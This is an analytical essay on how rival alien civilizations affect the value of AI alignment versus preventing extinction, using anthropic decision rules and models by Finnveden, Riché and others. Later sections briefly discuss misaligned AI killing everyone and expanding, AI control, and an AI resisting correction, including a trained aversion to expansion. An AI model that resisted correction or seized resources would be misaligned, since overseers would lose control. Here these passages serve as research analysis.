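Under other rules, we probably have no rivals. The Center on Long-Term Risk applied each rule to the same model with three different priors for the number of hard steps, which affects how common civilizations are. The table gives the chance that no other expanding civilization ever appears in a volume the size of the observable universe. For ADT, the figures are shares of decision weight instead of probabilities.

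| Rule | Prior with few civilizations | Middle prior | Prior with many civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| ADT, valuing total good | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ADT, valuing average good | 94% | 89% | 70% |
| SSA, counting all observers | 95% | 89% | 68% |
| SSA, leaving out observers in expanding civilizations | 92% | 85% | 64% |

Changing the prior shifts the lower rows by up to 28 percentage points but barely changes the top two. The choice of rule determines whether we are nearly certain that we have rivals or strongly expect that we don't.

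The two ADT rows use the same facts and probabilities, and differ only in what the chooser values. For example, a sparse universe might have one civilization like ours, which fills 100 units of space and leaves 900 empty, while a crowded universe has 20 that fill 50 units each. Someone who wants more total good, and counts all copies, affects 100 units in the sparse universe and 1,000 in the crowded one, so the crowded universe matters ten times as much. Someone who wants to raise the average quality of life cares about the share of all lives that the copies affect. That share is 100% in both universes, so crowding doesn't make a universe matter more, and the prior matters much more.

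The SSA results also depend on how long planets can stay habitable, which astronomers may one day determine. The Center on Long-Term Risk tried a prior that gave only a 0.3% chance that the maximum is below ten billion years. SSA without observers in expanding civilizations then gave a 58% chance that we are alone, down from 85%. In another test, which ruled out any maximum below 30 billion years and spread the other priors evenly, the figure was 59%. It fell to 40% when the evidence was only that we don't live inside an expanding civilization's territory, rather than that we also can't see one. Discovering that planets around red dwarfs can support advanced life would thus make rivals much more likely under SSA. It would hardly matter to someone who uses SIA, which already implies that we have rivals.

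The replacement fraction varies in the same way. For someone who counts copies and values total good, Finnveden's model gives 64%, and graphs published by the Center on Long-Term Risk imply about 84%. For someone who doesn't count copies, the figures are at most 1% and at most 50%, respectively. Finnveden's limit is so low because the prior makes life extremely rare, and nothing offsets that when copies aren't counted. The other limit is 50% because about half the probability in the Center's model falls on cases with fewer than around three expanding civilizations per reachable universe, too few to fill much of our share. Only the 64% is reported directly. The other three figures are approximate because they come from measuring or eyeballing curves on graphs.

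None of these replacement fractions changes the stakes of alignment, which depend on the size of our share. If misaligned AI expands from Earth, it takes and holds the space that aligned AI would have held, so rivals get no more than they would if the AI were aligned.

### Does a twentyfold cut matter?

If Earth gets 5% of the reachable universe instead of all of it, and value is proportional to space, the stakes fall by a factor of 20. Finnveden thinks this should hardly affect which causes people work on today, because estimates of how much the far future could contain already differ by tens of orders of magnitude.

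Suppose, for example, that a project has a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of making AI aligned instead of misaligned, and the same money could save 1,000 people now. If aligned AI would create 10³⁰ more good lives, the project is worth 10¹⁵ lives in expectation, or 5 × 10¹³ after the factor-of-20 cut. Both figures are far larger than 1,000. But if aligned AI would create only 10¹⁹ more good lives, the project is worth 10,000 lives before the cut and 500 after it, so the cut reverses the choice. The cut matters to someone who is close to indifferent between the two options, either because they expect a modest future or because they think they have very little influence over it.

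It can also matter when both options depend on the size of the future. The uncertainty about that size, which spans tens of orders of magnitude, then affects both options equally and cancels out, so smaller factors decide the comparison.

The twentyfold cut in the importance of alignment work applies in full to someone who expects rivals, uses SIA and counts only what our own civilization does. The importance doesn't fall that much for someone who uses ADT and values total good, because our copies' combined share of the universe can still be large.

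In *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson criticizes the common view that all future value is in our hands. If grabby aliens exist, he argues, we control only our descendants' experience over the next billion years or so, give or take a factor of ten, plus whatever influence they have on other cultures after that. He still considers the part that depends on us "an astronomical amount".

### Is it more urgent to set out?

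Competition seems like a reason to hurry, which could leave less time to work on alignment. Without rivals, a year's delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and Ord finds nearly the same proportion for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of light speed. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that because galaxies come in clusters, a century's delay might lose nothing useful.

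Olson works out what happens when there is a rival. Astronomers on Earth see the first light from a civilization that began expanding 3 billion light years away, and Earth starts its own expansion at once. Both civilizations travel at the same speed, and each keeps what it reaches first. The border between them is a hyperboloid, a curved surface that bends around the later civilization. Olson's formula for the volume inside it gives the following shares of the reachable universe, and its rate of change gives the cost of waiting another year:

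| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Earth's share without the rival | Earth's share with the rival | Part of that share lost per year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1 in 3.7 billion |
| 0.6 | 22% | 5.9% | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| 0.75 | 42% | 6.9% | 1 in 900 million |
| 0.9 | 73% | 4.7% | 1 in 320 million |
| 0.99 | 97% | 0.6% | 1 in 30 million |

Faster travel helps Earth only up to about three quarters of light speed. Beyond that, the rival's head start outweighs the gain, because a civilization expanding at 99% of light speed has already covered 99% of the distance to us when light from the start of its expansion arrives. This assumes the laws of physics set the same speed limit for both sides; if only Earth could travel faster, it would still gain. The distance to the rival matters much less. Over a wide range of speeds, Earth's final volume changes by no more than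 a factor of about two whether the rival starts just outside our own supercluster or 8 billion light years away.

A second rival limits Earth's expansion considerably more. If two rivals appear 3 billion light years away, at right angles to each other in the sky, and all three civilizations travel faster than about 76% of light speed, Earth's expansion ends at a rival's border in every direction.

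We are unlikely to find ourselves in this position soon. Even in its universe with 7,000 expanding civilizations per observable-sized volume, the Center on Long-Term Risk puts the chance that light from one reaches us in the next century at about one in 20 million. Rivals we can't see yet would still limit our share, however, and a similar calculation shows what waiting would cost. Suppose civilizations on all sides set out when we do, D light years away, and everyone travels at a fraction v of light speed. Each border lies about halfway, at D/2. If we wait a year, the borders end up about v/2 light years closer to us. Because volume depends on the cube of distance, we lose a fraction

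3 × (v/2) / (D/2) = 3v/D

If rivals are a billion light years away and expansion speeds are close to that of light, the loss is about one part in 330 million per year. For the loss to reach one part in a million per year, the rivals would have to be only 3 million light years away, slightly farther than the Andromeda galaxy.

If we have rivals, delay therefore loses a larger share of what we would get, but not enough to justify rushing. In Olson's example at three quarters of light speed, a century's delay loses about one part in 9 million. If aligned AI is worth 1 per unit of volume and misaligned AI 0.1, spending that century on alignment would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of aligned AI by one in 8 million, compared with one in 45 million if we are alone. At 99% of light speed, the century of work would have to raise the chance by about one in 270,000. All of these are tiny improvements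 for a century of work, though this assumes no other disaster strikes in the meantime.

The rival hardly changes the number of galaxies Earth loses by waiting. At three quarters of light speed, and with Ord's figure for the density of galaxies, Earth loses about 1.4 galaxies per year of delay with the rival and 1.3 without it. The share lost each year is higher with the rival mainly because Earth has fewer galaxies to begin with. The rival makes more difference to what happens to the lost galaxies, since about 85% of the lost volume ends up inside its territory instead of staying unused forever. Someone who expects the rival to use that space about as well as we would has even less reason to hurry, and someone who expects it to create suffering there has more.

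## Human extinction compared with misaligned AI when others could take our place

If a pandemic kills everyone before anything has left Earth, other civilizations can still settle the galaxies that people would have reached. A misaligned AI that kills everyone and then expands will occupy those galaxies itself. If the AI creates nothing of value, the two disasters are equally bad in an otherwise empty universe, but the pandemic is less bad if other civilizations would do some good with the galaxies.

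*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) is a written debate on whether to put more effort into preventing extinction or into improving the futures in which we survive. In it, the philosopher Will MacAskill distinguished human extinction, which leaves no people or descendants of people, from total extinction, which leaves no intelligent life from Earth, including AI. An AI that kills everyone and builds its own civilization causes human extinction but not total extinction. Other civilizations can take our place only if nothing expands from Earth, either because no intelligent life is left here or because the surviving people or AI never leave the solar system. Under these definitions, most alignment work counts as improving the future rather than preventing extinction.

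### What cancels and what doesn't

As before, V is the volume that a civilization from Earth would claim, a is the value per unit of volume if its AI is aligned, and m is the value if the AI is misaligned. Let r be the replacement fraction, and let b be the value per unit of volume that aliens would create, which could be high or low. The space in question then ends up worth:

- V × a if aligned AI expands;
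- V × m if misaligned AI expands;
- V × r × b if nothing expands from Earth.

Everywhere else, aliens do the same thing in all three cases, so we can leave that out.

Getting aligned instead of misaligned AI gains

V × (a − m)

Aliens who arrive late find the space taken whether the AI holding it is aligned or misaligned, so the stakes of alignment do not depend on r or b. Aliens reduce those stakes only by reducing V, and V is about 5% of the reachable universe in Finnveden's model.

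Getting aligned AI instead of extinction gains

V × (a − r × b)

Aliens matter here because they leave us a smaller share of the universe and would have used part of that share if we weren't there.

The cancellation is exact only if both kinds of AI would claim the same space. Suppose an aligned AI claims a tenth less because its makers took longer to build it, and aliens fill 85% of the difference (roughly the proportion in Olson's example of a delayed launch). If a is 1, m is 0 and b is 0.5, the stakes per unit of volume are 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.94, so the aliens make up a little under half of the value lost to the delay. The cancellation also requires value to add up across civilizations. If good things have diminishing returns across the whole universe, what aliens have already built elsewhere affects how much our share is worth.

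### The comparison in numbers

Let a = 1, m = 0, b = 0.5 and r be Finnveden's 0.64. If nothing expands from Earth, the space we would have claimed ends up worth 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32 times what it would have been worth under aligned AI.

| Change | Gain if we are alone | Gain with rivals, per unit of our share | Gain with rivals, if our share is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From extinction to aligned expansion | 1 | 0.68 | 0.034 |
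| From misaligned to aligned expansion | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| From misaligned expansion to no expansion | 0 | 0.32 | 0.016 |

With rivals, preventing extinction and aligning AI are both worth far less in absolute terms, because our share of space is much smaller. But alignment is now worth about one and a half times as much as preventing extinction, whereas the two were equal without rivals. The ratio would be 2.8 if aliens used space as well as we would, and 1 if they created nothing of value. Crowded universes combine a small share with a high replacement fraction, but we can still multiply the 5% by the 64%, because the 64% is a proportion of all the space we can expect to get.

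Finnveden's wider range for the replacement fraction is 30% to 95%. As the fraction rises across that range, with the same value for aliens, the gain per unit of our share from preventing extinction falls from 0.85 to 0.525, and the gain from stopping a misaligned AI from expanding rises from 0.15 to 0.475.

Rivals can also reverse the ranking of the two disasters. If a misaligned AI would create a little value, say 0.1 per unit, it is better than extinction by 0.1 in an empty universe but worse by 0.22 when there are rivals. Misaligned expansion is worse than extinction whenever m is less than r × b.

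People had made the argument in words before. *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance*, a forum post, argues that a rogue AI would probably keep the surrounding resources for itself, while a biotechnology or nanotechnology disaster would leave alien colonization relatively likely. It concludes that if alien values overlap with ours, we should put more effort into preventing disasters like rogue AI that would keep aliens out. In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden credits many of the ideas to an earlier essay by Brian Tomasik.

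Some forum writers go further and argue that extinction would hardly matter in the long run if aliens live nearby. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because it would also prevent everything people might have gone on to do. If aliens would do those things instead, the last 1% of deaths would be no worse than any other 1%.

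That conclusion holds only if r is close to 1 and aliens are about as good as us. In Finnveden's model, about 360 million galaxies, or 1.8% of the reachable universe, would stay empty forever without us. If value is proportional to space, losing those galaxies is still vastly worse than losing Earth's present population. Rivals weaken the case for preventing extinction relative to the case for alignment, but they don't remove Parfit's reason for caring about extinction.

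### Survival doesn't guarantee aligned AI

The 0.68 in the table is the gain from replacing extinction with *aligned* expansion. Work to prevent pandemics or nuclear war doesn't guarantee this gain, because the people it saves may later build misaligned AI.

Let p be the chance that something expands from Earth, and let v be the average value per unit of volume if it does, counting both aligned and misaligned AI. The expected value of the space is then

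(p × V × v) + ((1 − p) × V × r × b)

which we can rearrange as

(V × r × b) + (V × p × (v − r × b))

The first part is the value aliens would have created in the space without us. It doesn't depend on p or v, so Finnveden uses only the second part. Raising v by one unit adds V × p, whatever aliens are like, while raising p by one unit adds V × (v − r × b).

With r at 0.64, preventing extinction keeps 36% of its value if aliens are as good as us on average, and about 70% if they are half as good. If they do as much harm as we do good, it is worth 1.64 times as much as it would be if aliens didn't matter. Someone who expects even our own expansion to do more harm than good could still favour it as a way of keeping out something worse. The aliens would have to be at least 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as bad per unit of volume. (Finnveden gives 1.4, which corresponds to a replacement fraction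 of about 0.7.)

If aligned AI is worth 1 and misaligned AI 0, v is the chance that AI is aligned, given that something expands. Suppose this chance is 50%. If we are alone, preventing extinction gains 0.5 per unit of volume. With rivals, it gains 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18, a cut of nearly two thirds. If the chance of alignment is below 32%, the gain is negative. Preventing extinction would still save everyone alive today, but it would make the distant future worse on average, because we would probably fill space with something worthless when aliens would have made better use of that space.

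But this result depends on holding b at 0.5 while our own prospects get worse. Aliens presumably have to align their AI too, so if alignment is difficult for everyone, b falls along with v. If the two are always equal, preventing extinction gains 0.36 × v, which is never negative. Survival therefore makes the distant future worse only if humanity is considerably worse at alignment than the typical civilization that would replace us, or if our aims are worse.

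### The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis

In 2025, the researcher Maxime Riché proposed the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, which holds that little value would be lost if Earth never produced a space-faring civilization. It combines two claims:

- Civ-Saturation: other civilizations would eventually take most of the resources that ours would have used.
- Civ-Similarity: they would create about as much value from each unit of resources as ours would.

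Riché measures how far the hypothesis holds by dividing the value of the future without a civilization from Earth by its value with one. In the notation above, this ratio is (r × b) / v. Riché estimates that others would recover 84% of our resources and use them 90% as well, which gives a ratio of about 75%. Preventing extinction would then have about a quarter of the value it would have if nobody could replace us.

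The 84% figure assumes that we count the choices of our exact copies. Riché acknowledged at Tremlett's symposium that the saturation claim may be quite wrong under causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice itself causes. Without copies, the replacement fraction is at most 1% in Finnveden's model and 50% in the Center on Long-Term Risk's. Multiplying these by Riché's 90% for similarity gives a ratio of at most about 1% in the first model and 45% in the second.

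The 90% is even less certain. Riché's best guess is higher, between 95% and 99%, but with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 25% and 200%. The main argument is that we know so little about how a civilization's origins affect what it does billions of years later that we have no good reason to expect ours to be better or worse than others. This is a reasonable argument about averages, but the estimate could change a lot if we learn more. At 25% similarity, the overall ratio would fall to 21%. At 200%, it would be 168%, and preventing extinction would do more harm than good in the long run.

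Riché then compares four kinds of work in a simple model. An aligned civilization from Earth is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth 0. All aligned AI expands, but only half of misaligned AI does. In the optimistic case, AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. The chance that something expands is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, and two thirds of what expands is aligned. At 75% neutrality, an Earth that never expands is worth 0.75 × 2/3, or 0.5. In the pessimistic case, AI has only a 1% chance of being aligned.

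The model also assumes that a probability near 50% is easier to change than one near 0 or 100%. It represents this by multiplying the gain from changing a probability x by x × (1 − x). The results are in arbitrary units, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

| Kind of work | Optimistic, 0% neutrality | Optimistic, 75% neutrality | Pessimistic, 0% neutrality | Pessimistic, 75% neutrality |
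|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing nuclear and biological extinction risk | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Stopping misaligned AI from expanding | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Making whatever expands more likely to be aligned | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Splitting effort equally between alignment and survival | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

In the optimistic case, survival is worth 0.67 without neutrality, because two thirds of expanding civilizations are aligned. With 75% neutrality, it is worth 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17. Multiplying these values by 0.75 × 0.25 gives the 0.12 and 0.03 in the top row. The value of making whatever expands more likely to be aligned stays at 0.22 because, as explained earlier, the aliens' contribution cancels out.

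The model probably overstates the value of stopping misaligned AI from expanding (the second row). This work helps only if AI is misaligned, which happens half the time in the optimistic case. If equal effort shifts the odds of each conditional event equally, the 0.12 should be about 0.06. The same correction reduces the 0.22 to 0.17, because better alignment affects distant space only in the 75% of cases where something expands. Stopping misaligned AI from expanding is then worth 38% as much as alignment work, instead of 56%. The order of the rows at 75% neutrality doesn't change.

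### Keeping a misaligned AI at home

Confining a worthless AI to Earth leaves room for other civilizations to settle the galaxies it would have taken. If there are no others, those galaxies stay empty and nobody gains. Riché calls work of this kind "Plan B" and suggests training early AI systems to prefer not to colonize space. Developers would remove this preference once they had an AI that reliably accepted correction. Hanson suggests the reverse, that designers should ensure ambition before friendliness.

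The danger is that the preference might persist in an AI that turned out to be aligned. With the earlier numbers, stopping a misaligned AI from expanding gains 0.32 and stopping an aligned one loses 0.68. Plan B is therefore worthwhile only if it is more than about 2.1 times as likely to stop a misaligned AI as an aligned one. It also requires developers to give an AI a lasting aversion to expansion after failing to give it the goals they wanted. That is possible, since a single prohibition may be easier to teach than a full set of human values, but an AI that resists all other correction might resist this too.

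A misaligned AI might also fail to expand even if no one stops it. Riché gives three reasons. Killing everyone is easier than killing everyone and surviving, because AI will probably be able to do the intellectual work needed for the killing before machines can do all the manual work that keeps it running. Conflicts between AIs might happen so quickly that none of them has time to think carefully, which would make them less capable. And developers may train AI systems not to care about their own survival, even if that training doesn't fully work.

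The cancellation applies only to AI that expands. If half of misaligned AIs kill everyone and stop, the average outcome of misalignment is worth half of 0.32, or 0.16, and replacing it with aligned expansion gains 0.84 instead of 1. Rivals could take our place after an AI that stops, just as they could after a deadly pandemic, so preventing either is worth less than it would be without rivals.

It also complicates the case for AI control, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing disasters even if they are misaligned. The early systems that control methods are designed for may be strong enough to destroy humanity but too weak to survive without it. Stopping such a system prevents human extinction, an outcome worth 0.32 to the distant future, and gives people another chance, but the next AI might be misaligned and strong enough to expand. If the second chance leads to either aligned or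 misaligned expansion, it is an improvement when the probability of aligned expansion is above 32%. Riché thinks control work is unlikely to have a negative effect overall, and calls this part of the argument speculative. Control might also give people more time to solve alignment, which would raise the probability of aligned expansion.

### Steering our own future but not theirs

Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, objected to the similarity claim at Tremlett's symposium on 17 March 2025. He argued that we can steer what humans do with the future towards what we think best, but have no control over what aliens do. Riché replied that the claim compares the average value humans and aliens would create, not how much anyone can change that value.

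The formula covers both points. Steering raises v, which gains V × p however good or bad the aliens are. This is a reason to work on alignment, as Riché agrees. Steering makes survival more important only if people's future efforts will make our civilization better than the ones that would replace it. For example, if v and b are both 0.5, survival gains 0.18. If later generations will raise v to 0.6 and aliens will make no similar effort, survival gains 0.28. But aliens presumably have reformers too, and a fair estimate of b should already include what they achieve.

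John also asked whether letting aliens take over was much different from releasing a misaligned AGI. Riché thinks it is. Humanity and alien civilizations all belong to one group, intelligent species that might or might not align their AI. If we know nothing that sets us apart, we should expect the same from any of them. A misaligned AI is a known failure, so we can't expect it to do as well as the average member. The distinction is sound, but some of the civilizations that reach our share of space will themselves be misaligned AIs, and the average has to include them.

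MacAskill was sympathetic to treating humanity as a typical civilization but thought this approach was incomplete. If a worldwide effort could make our future much better or much worse, it seems arbitrary to assign aliens exactly the value we currently expect for ourselves. It would make more sense to ask whether our prospects are better or worse than those of a civilization chosen at random. Riché answered that this is unlikely to be a big problem if our efforts change the value of the future by less than about 1%, which may be the case until someone is choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI.

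That may be true of one person's work, but it is harder to accept for humanity as a whole. Riché's own scenarios use a 50% and a 1% chance of alignment. If we learned which was closer to our own chance, and had no reason to think the same held for other civilizations, we would learn a lot about whether humanity is better than average. The similarity claim is therefore a starting point for people who know nothing about how humanity compares, and evidence about how AI development is going could change their estimate a lot.

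MacAskill also thought, and Riché agreed, that replacement could reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. The reduction is a factor of four at 75% neutrality and reaches ten only at 90%. A larger reduction would require new evidence, for example that another intelligent species would soon evolve on Earth or that intelligent life can appear around red dwarfs.

### How much this changes priorities

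A factor of four matters less if the two dangers differ greatly in probability. A participant posting as finm put the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1%, because finm found it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. MacAskill's estimate was 1% to 5%, counting cases where people and most other mammals die this century and no technological species ever evolves again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, estimated a 90% chance that misaligned AI will wipe out life on Earth, and counted this as extinction on the grounds that the AI probably wouldn't matter morally. For replacement, though, it matters only whether the AI takes up space, which it can do without being conscious.

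Take a 3% chance of total extinction and, for illustration, a 20% chance of misaligned expansion, with aligned expansion in the remaining 77% of cases. The average value of expansion is then 0.77 / 0.97, or about 0.79. Removing a tenth of each danger gains:

| Work | Gain if we are alone | Gain with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 0.003 × 0.79 = 0.0024 | 0.003 × (0.79 − 0.32) = 0.0014 |
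| Making misaligned AI aligned | 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 | 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 |

Both columns show value per unit of our share. Alignment is about 8 times as valuable as preventing extinction if we are alone, and 14 times if we have rivals. Most of alignment's advantage comes from the example's assumed probabilities rather than from aliens. Someone who thought extinction was more likely than misaligned AI could reach the opposite ranking in both columns.

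The ranking also depends on whether good values last. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out at Tremlett's symposium that extinction is permanent, while improvements in values and institutions may wash out. MacAskill replied that values are more likely to become locked in this century than humanity is to go extinct. Suppose that AI has an even chance of being aligned, and that if its values wash out, any civilization from Earth ends up worth 0.5 per unit. The gain from alignment then falls in proportion to the chance of washing out, while the gain from survival stays at 0.5 if we are alone and 0.18 with rivals. Alignment therefore gains more than survival if the chance of washing out is below 50% when we are alone, or below 82% with rivals.

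It may be hard to separate work on preventing extinction from work on improving the futures in which we survive. jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, complained that few projects predictably do more for one than for the other, so there is little to gain from settling which matters more. OscarD, another symposium participant, also found it surprisingly hard to think of examples. A more careful transition to superintelligent AI, for instance, would help with both. But OscarD did find that if preventing extinction matters less, work on asteroids and supervolcanoes looks worse, AI control loses some of its appeal, and work on the rights of digital minds gains some.

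Work against pandemics falls between preventing extinction and aligning AI. OscarD doubted that a pandemic would kill everyone without help from AI, but thought a severe one might destroy liberal democratic institutions or make the survivors more willing to cooperate. If a pandemic would affect which values guide AI, preventing it is partly alignment work, and the formula for extinction undercounts the benefit.

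By Riché's count, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave 4.0% of its 2024 grants to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% to risks from advanced AI. These figures leave out a broad category of grants for building up the field as a whole. A fourfold cut in the long-term value of survival could still justify moving some of the biosecurity money to alignment, though saving people alive today is a good reason to fund biosecurity whatever aliens do.

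MacAskill thinks most people would pay far more to avoid extinction than to improve the distant future. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, from which he calculates that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Very few people want to pay to make the future left by a misaligned AI somewhat better. If so, Plan B could be a good use of a small amount of money despite ranking low in the table, because hardly anyone has tried the easiest projects. Other participants doubted that a figure meant for comparing small safety measures could be used to estimate what a country would pay to survive.

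Some forum writers argue that the existence of aliens should make us more willing to gamble, since aliens would take our place if we lost. Suppose we can choose between a safe future worth 0.6 and a gamble with an even chance of a future worth 1 or extinction. If we are alone, the gamble is worth 0.5, so we should refuse it. If aliens would replace us and produce a future worth 0.32, the gamble is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.66, so we should accept it, at least as far as distant space is concerned. But the argument doesn't apply to rushing ahead with advanced AI. If losing means that a worthless AI expands, nobody takes our place, and the gamble is worth 0.5 whether or not there are aliens.

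## How good other civilizations would be, and what dealings with them add

The comparison between extinction and misaligned AI assumed, for illustration, that aliens would use space half as well as aligned AI from Earth. We have never observed an alien civilization, so any figure has to come from an argument about what aliens would probably be like. Estimates range from about as good as us to less than a hundredth as good, and some writers think the figure could be negative.

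### The case that they are like us

Riché's best guess is that aliens would create 95% to 99% as much value as we would from the same resources, because we know of so little that would set us apart from them. Riché's post *The Convergent Path to the Stars* adds that even a striking peculiarity of humanity should change the estimate only slightly, since we can hardly predict how it would affect what our descendants do.

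Riché also argues that the aliens who matter most, those whose descendants take the most space, are more alike than aliens in general. Within each civilization, the character of those who shape its first superintelligent AI matters most. On Earth, that group might be ten people, or 10,000 if influence over AI is widely spread.

A series of contests narrows down who those people are. The chemistry that produces life soonest gets most of the space, and it is probably based on carbon and water. A planet that is too small loses its atmosphere and its core cools, while one that is too large keeps a thick, stormy atmosphere and may have gravity too strong for big animals. The first species able to build a technological civilization then dominates its planet, and it is probably social, big-brained and able to grip things. Later contests favour regions with good farmland and trade routes, states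 with strong economic incentives, companies that can pay for computing power, and finally individuals who are clever, wealthy or eager for influence.

These contests are better evidence about civilizations' abilities than about their goals. Two civilizations could both put ambitious engineers in charge of AI and still want completely different things. Riché also gives some reasons to expect similar goals. Natural selection should tend to make eating and safety pleasant and injury painful, and biologists know several ways that cooperation can evolve, such as helping relatives, returning favours and protecting a reputation. Civilizations that cooperate badly are also more likely to destroy themselves before they reach the stars. But Riché set out only the case for similarity and left the objections for later.

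The AI researcher Nate Soares draws a less comforting lesson from evolution. He thinks humans came to care about strangers because of an unusual combination of circumstances. Our ancestors' success depended on people outside their families, they were not clever enough to work out exactly when kindness would pay, and they developed civilization too quickly for natural selection to make them more selfish again. He is unsure how often this happens elsewhere. He tentatively guesses that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker, while fewer would be friendly.

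### Whose ideals count?

Finnveden points out that if there are no moral facts independent of what anyone values, you should expect humans to share your values more than aliens do, even if you know nothing about aliens, because you are human. He adds that goals might converge, so it is unclear how much difference this makes.

One forum commenter thinks this argument fails whether morality is objective or arbitrary. If it is objective, aliens are as likely to discover it as we are. If it is arbitrary, our own descendants will drift away from our values over billions of years. Neither point is decisive, because aliens could discover moral facts and not care about them. Our descendants' values could also drift and still end up closer to ours than aliens' values are, especially if AI fixes a civilization's goals early.

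How much a difference in goals matters depends on how hard it is to come close to the best possible future. At Tremlett's symposium, OscarD suggested that if value is proportional to resources, many good futures will probably achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible. If value levels off as resources grow, coming close to the best is much easier.

For example, suppose human-led futures have a 10% chance of finding the best use of space, worth 1 per unit of volume, and alien futures have a 1% chance. If every other use is worth 0.01, human futures are worth 0.109 on average and alien futures 0.020, or 18% as much. If every other use is worth 0.5, the averages are 0.55 and 0.505, so alien futures are worth 92% as much. The chances of finding the best use are the same in both cases, so someone could accept everything Riché says about how civilizations arise and still think alien futures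 would be much worse.

Aliens' differences from us could also be good. If a thousand galaxies of similar lives are worth less than a thousand galaxies of varied ones, aliens might add something that we could not. Soares suspects that the future would be better if we met aliens than if we were alone, even though we would control less space.

### Soares's odds

In 2022, Soares sorted possible futures into seven categories and gave odds for how things might turn out. He called the numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff. These are his odds for a humanity that never builds superintelligence or greatly enhances its own intelligence, but somehow keeps control of its share of the universe:

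| Category | What it means | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 10 | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as space full of glorious, merely human civilizations | 50 | 68% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as space full of fairly happy people of 2022 | 2 | 3% |
| Conscious "meh" | Less good, but no worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
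| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty space | 1 | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | about 0 | about 0% |

He expects aligned superintelligence to do much better than this. Misaligned AI would by default turn the reachable universe into a wasteland without value, up to the borders that distant aliens defend. He gives strong dystopia a probability of about zero in every case he considers, because it would require something to work deliberately against everything people care about.

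He imagines that a random alien species that has successfully aligned its own AI arrives tomorrow and takes over our share of space. He expects the result to be much better than empty space on average, and mostly "pretty good" or "meh". He doesn't expect more extreme outcomes, partly because he doubts that most advanced aliens are conscious. He puts the odds that many advanced species are conscious, rather than few, at 1 to 2 or 1 to 3, and adds a further one in four chance that his understanding of consciousness contains a huge mistake. He argues that something can steer the world very effectively without feeling anything. His example is an imaginary time machine that, without any thought, keeps resetting the universe until a chosen outcome happens.

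Soares suspects, without much confidence, that the alien future would be orders of magnitude worse than the human future in the table. That human future has a 14% chance of achieving at least 95% of the possible value, so it is worth between about 0.13 and 1, where 1 is all of the possible value. If "orders of magnitude" means a factor of 100, the alien future is worth roughly 0.001 to 0.01.

With Finnveden's replacement fraction of 64%, the space we would leave behind by going extinct would then be worth less than 0.7% of what aligned AI would have made of it, so replacement would hardly reduce the importance of survival. If others would recover 84% of our resources and use them 95% to 99% as well as we would, as Riché estimates, replacement would reduce that importance by 80% to 83%. The disagreement about the value of aliens matters far more here than whether the replacement fraction is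 50% or 80%.

It is hard to be confident in either figure. Soares's figure depends on a contested view of consciousness and on a standard of value so demanding that most successful civilizations fall far short of it. Riché's depends on treating our ignorance as a reason to expect equality. The middle of the range seems more sensible than either end, but only because we have so little evidence.

### If expansion does more harm than good

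Aliens might also make space worse than if it were empty. Finnveden refers readers to Tomasik, and to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, on whether this is likely. Aliens could cause vast suffering out of cruelty or without meaning to. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. In a discussion of Christiano's work on AI successors, one commenter argues that a superintelligence with no concern for suffering might therefore build huge numbers of workers that can feel pain. An alien civilization that cared only about its own kind could do the same.

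Finnveden's calculations show that harmful aliens make our survival more valuable, because we would keep them out of our share of space. Harmful aliens also reverse the case for keeping a misaligned AI from expanding. Suppose aliens are worth −0.5 per unit of volume, and a misaligned AI would fill space with lifeless machinery worth 0. If the AI expands, our share is worth 0. If it stays at home, aliens fill 64% of our share, which is then worth −0.32. Keeping the AI at home, which looks helpful when aliens are good, would therefore cause enormous harm.

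Someone who expects even aligned AI to do more harm than good might conclude that alignment makes the distant future worse. If aligned expansion is worth −0.1 and misaligned AI produces only lifeless machinery, worth 0, the stakes of alignment are −0.1. But if misaligned AI also creates suffering, and its expansion is worth −0.5, alignment gains 0.4.

People who worry about suffering disagree about which of these is more realistic. In another forum discussion, one commenter's best guess is that a universe under misaligned AI has negative value. Another thinks the worst possible use of computing power might be about five times as bad as the best use is good, but that suffering created as a side effect would be far less bad than that.

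### Aliens have to align their AI too

Some of the civilizations that reach our share of space will be misaligned AIs. If a fraction q of the expanding civilizations are aligned with their makers, the average value of aliens is

b = q × g + (1 − q) × m

where g is how good we would consider an alien civilization that got what it wanted, and m is the value of a misaligned AI. The arguments about evolution and ideals are about g. But q could be just as important, and estimates of aliens' value often leave it out.

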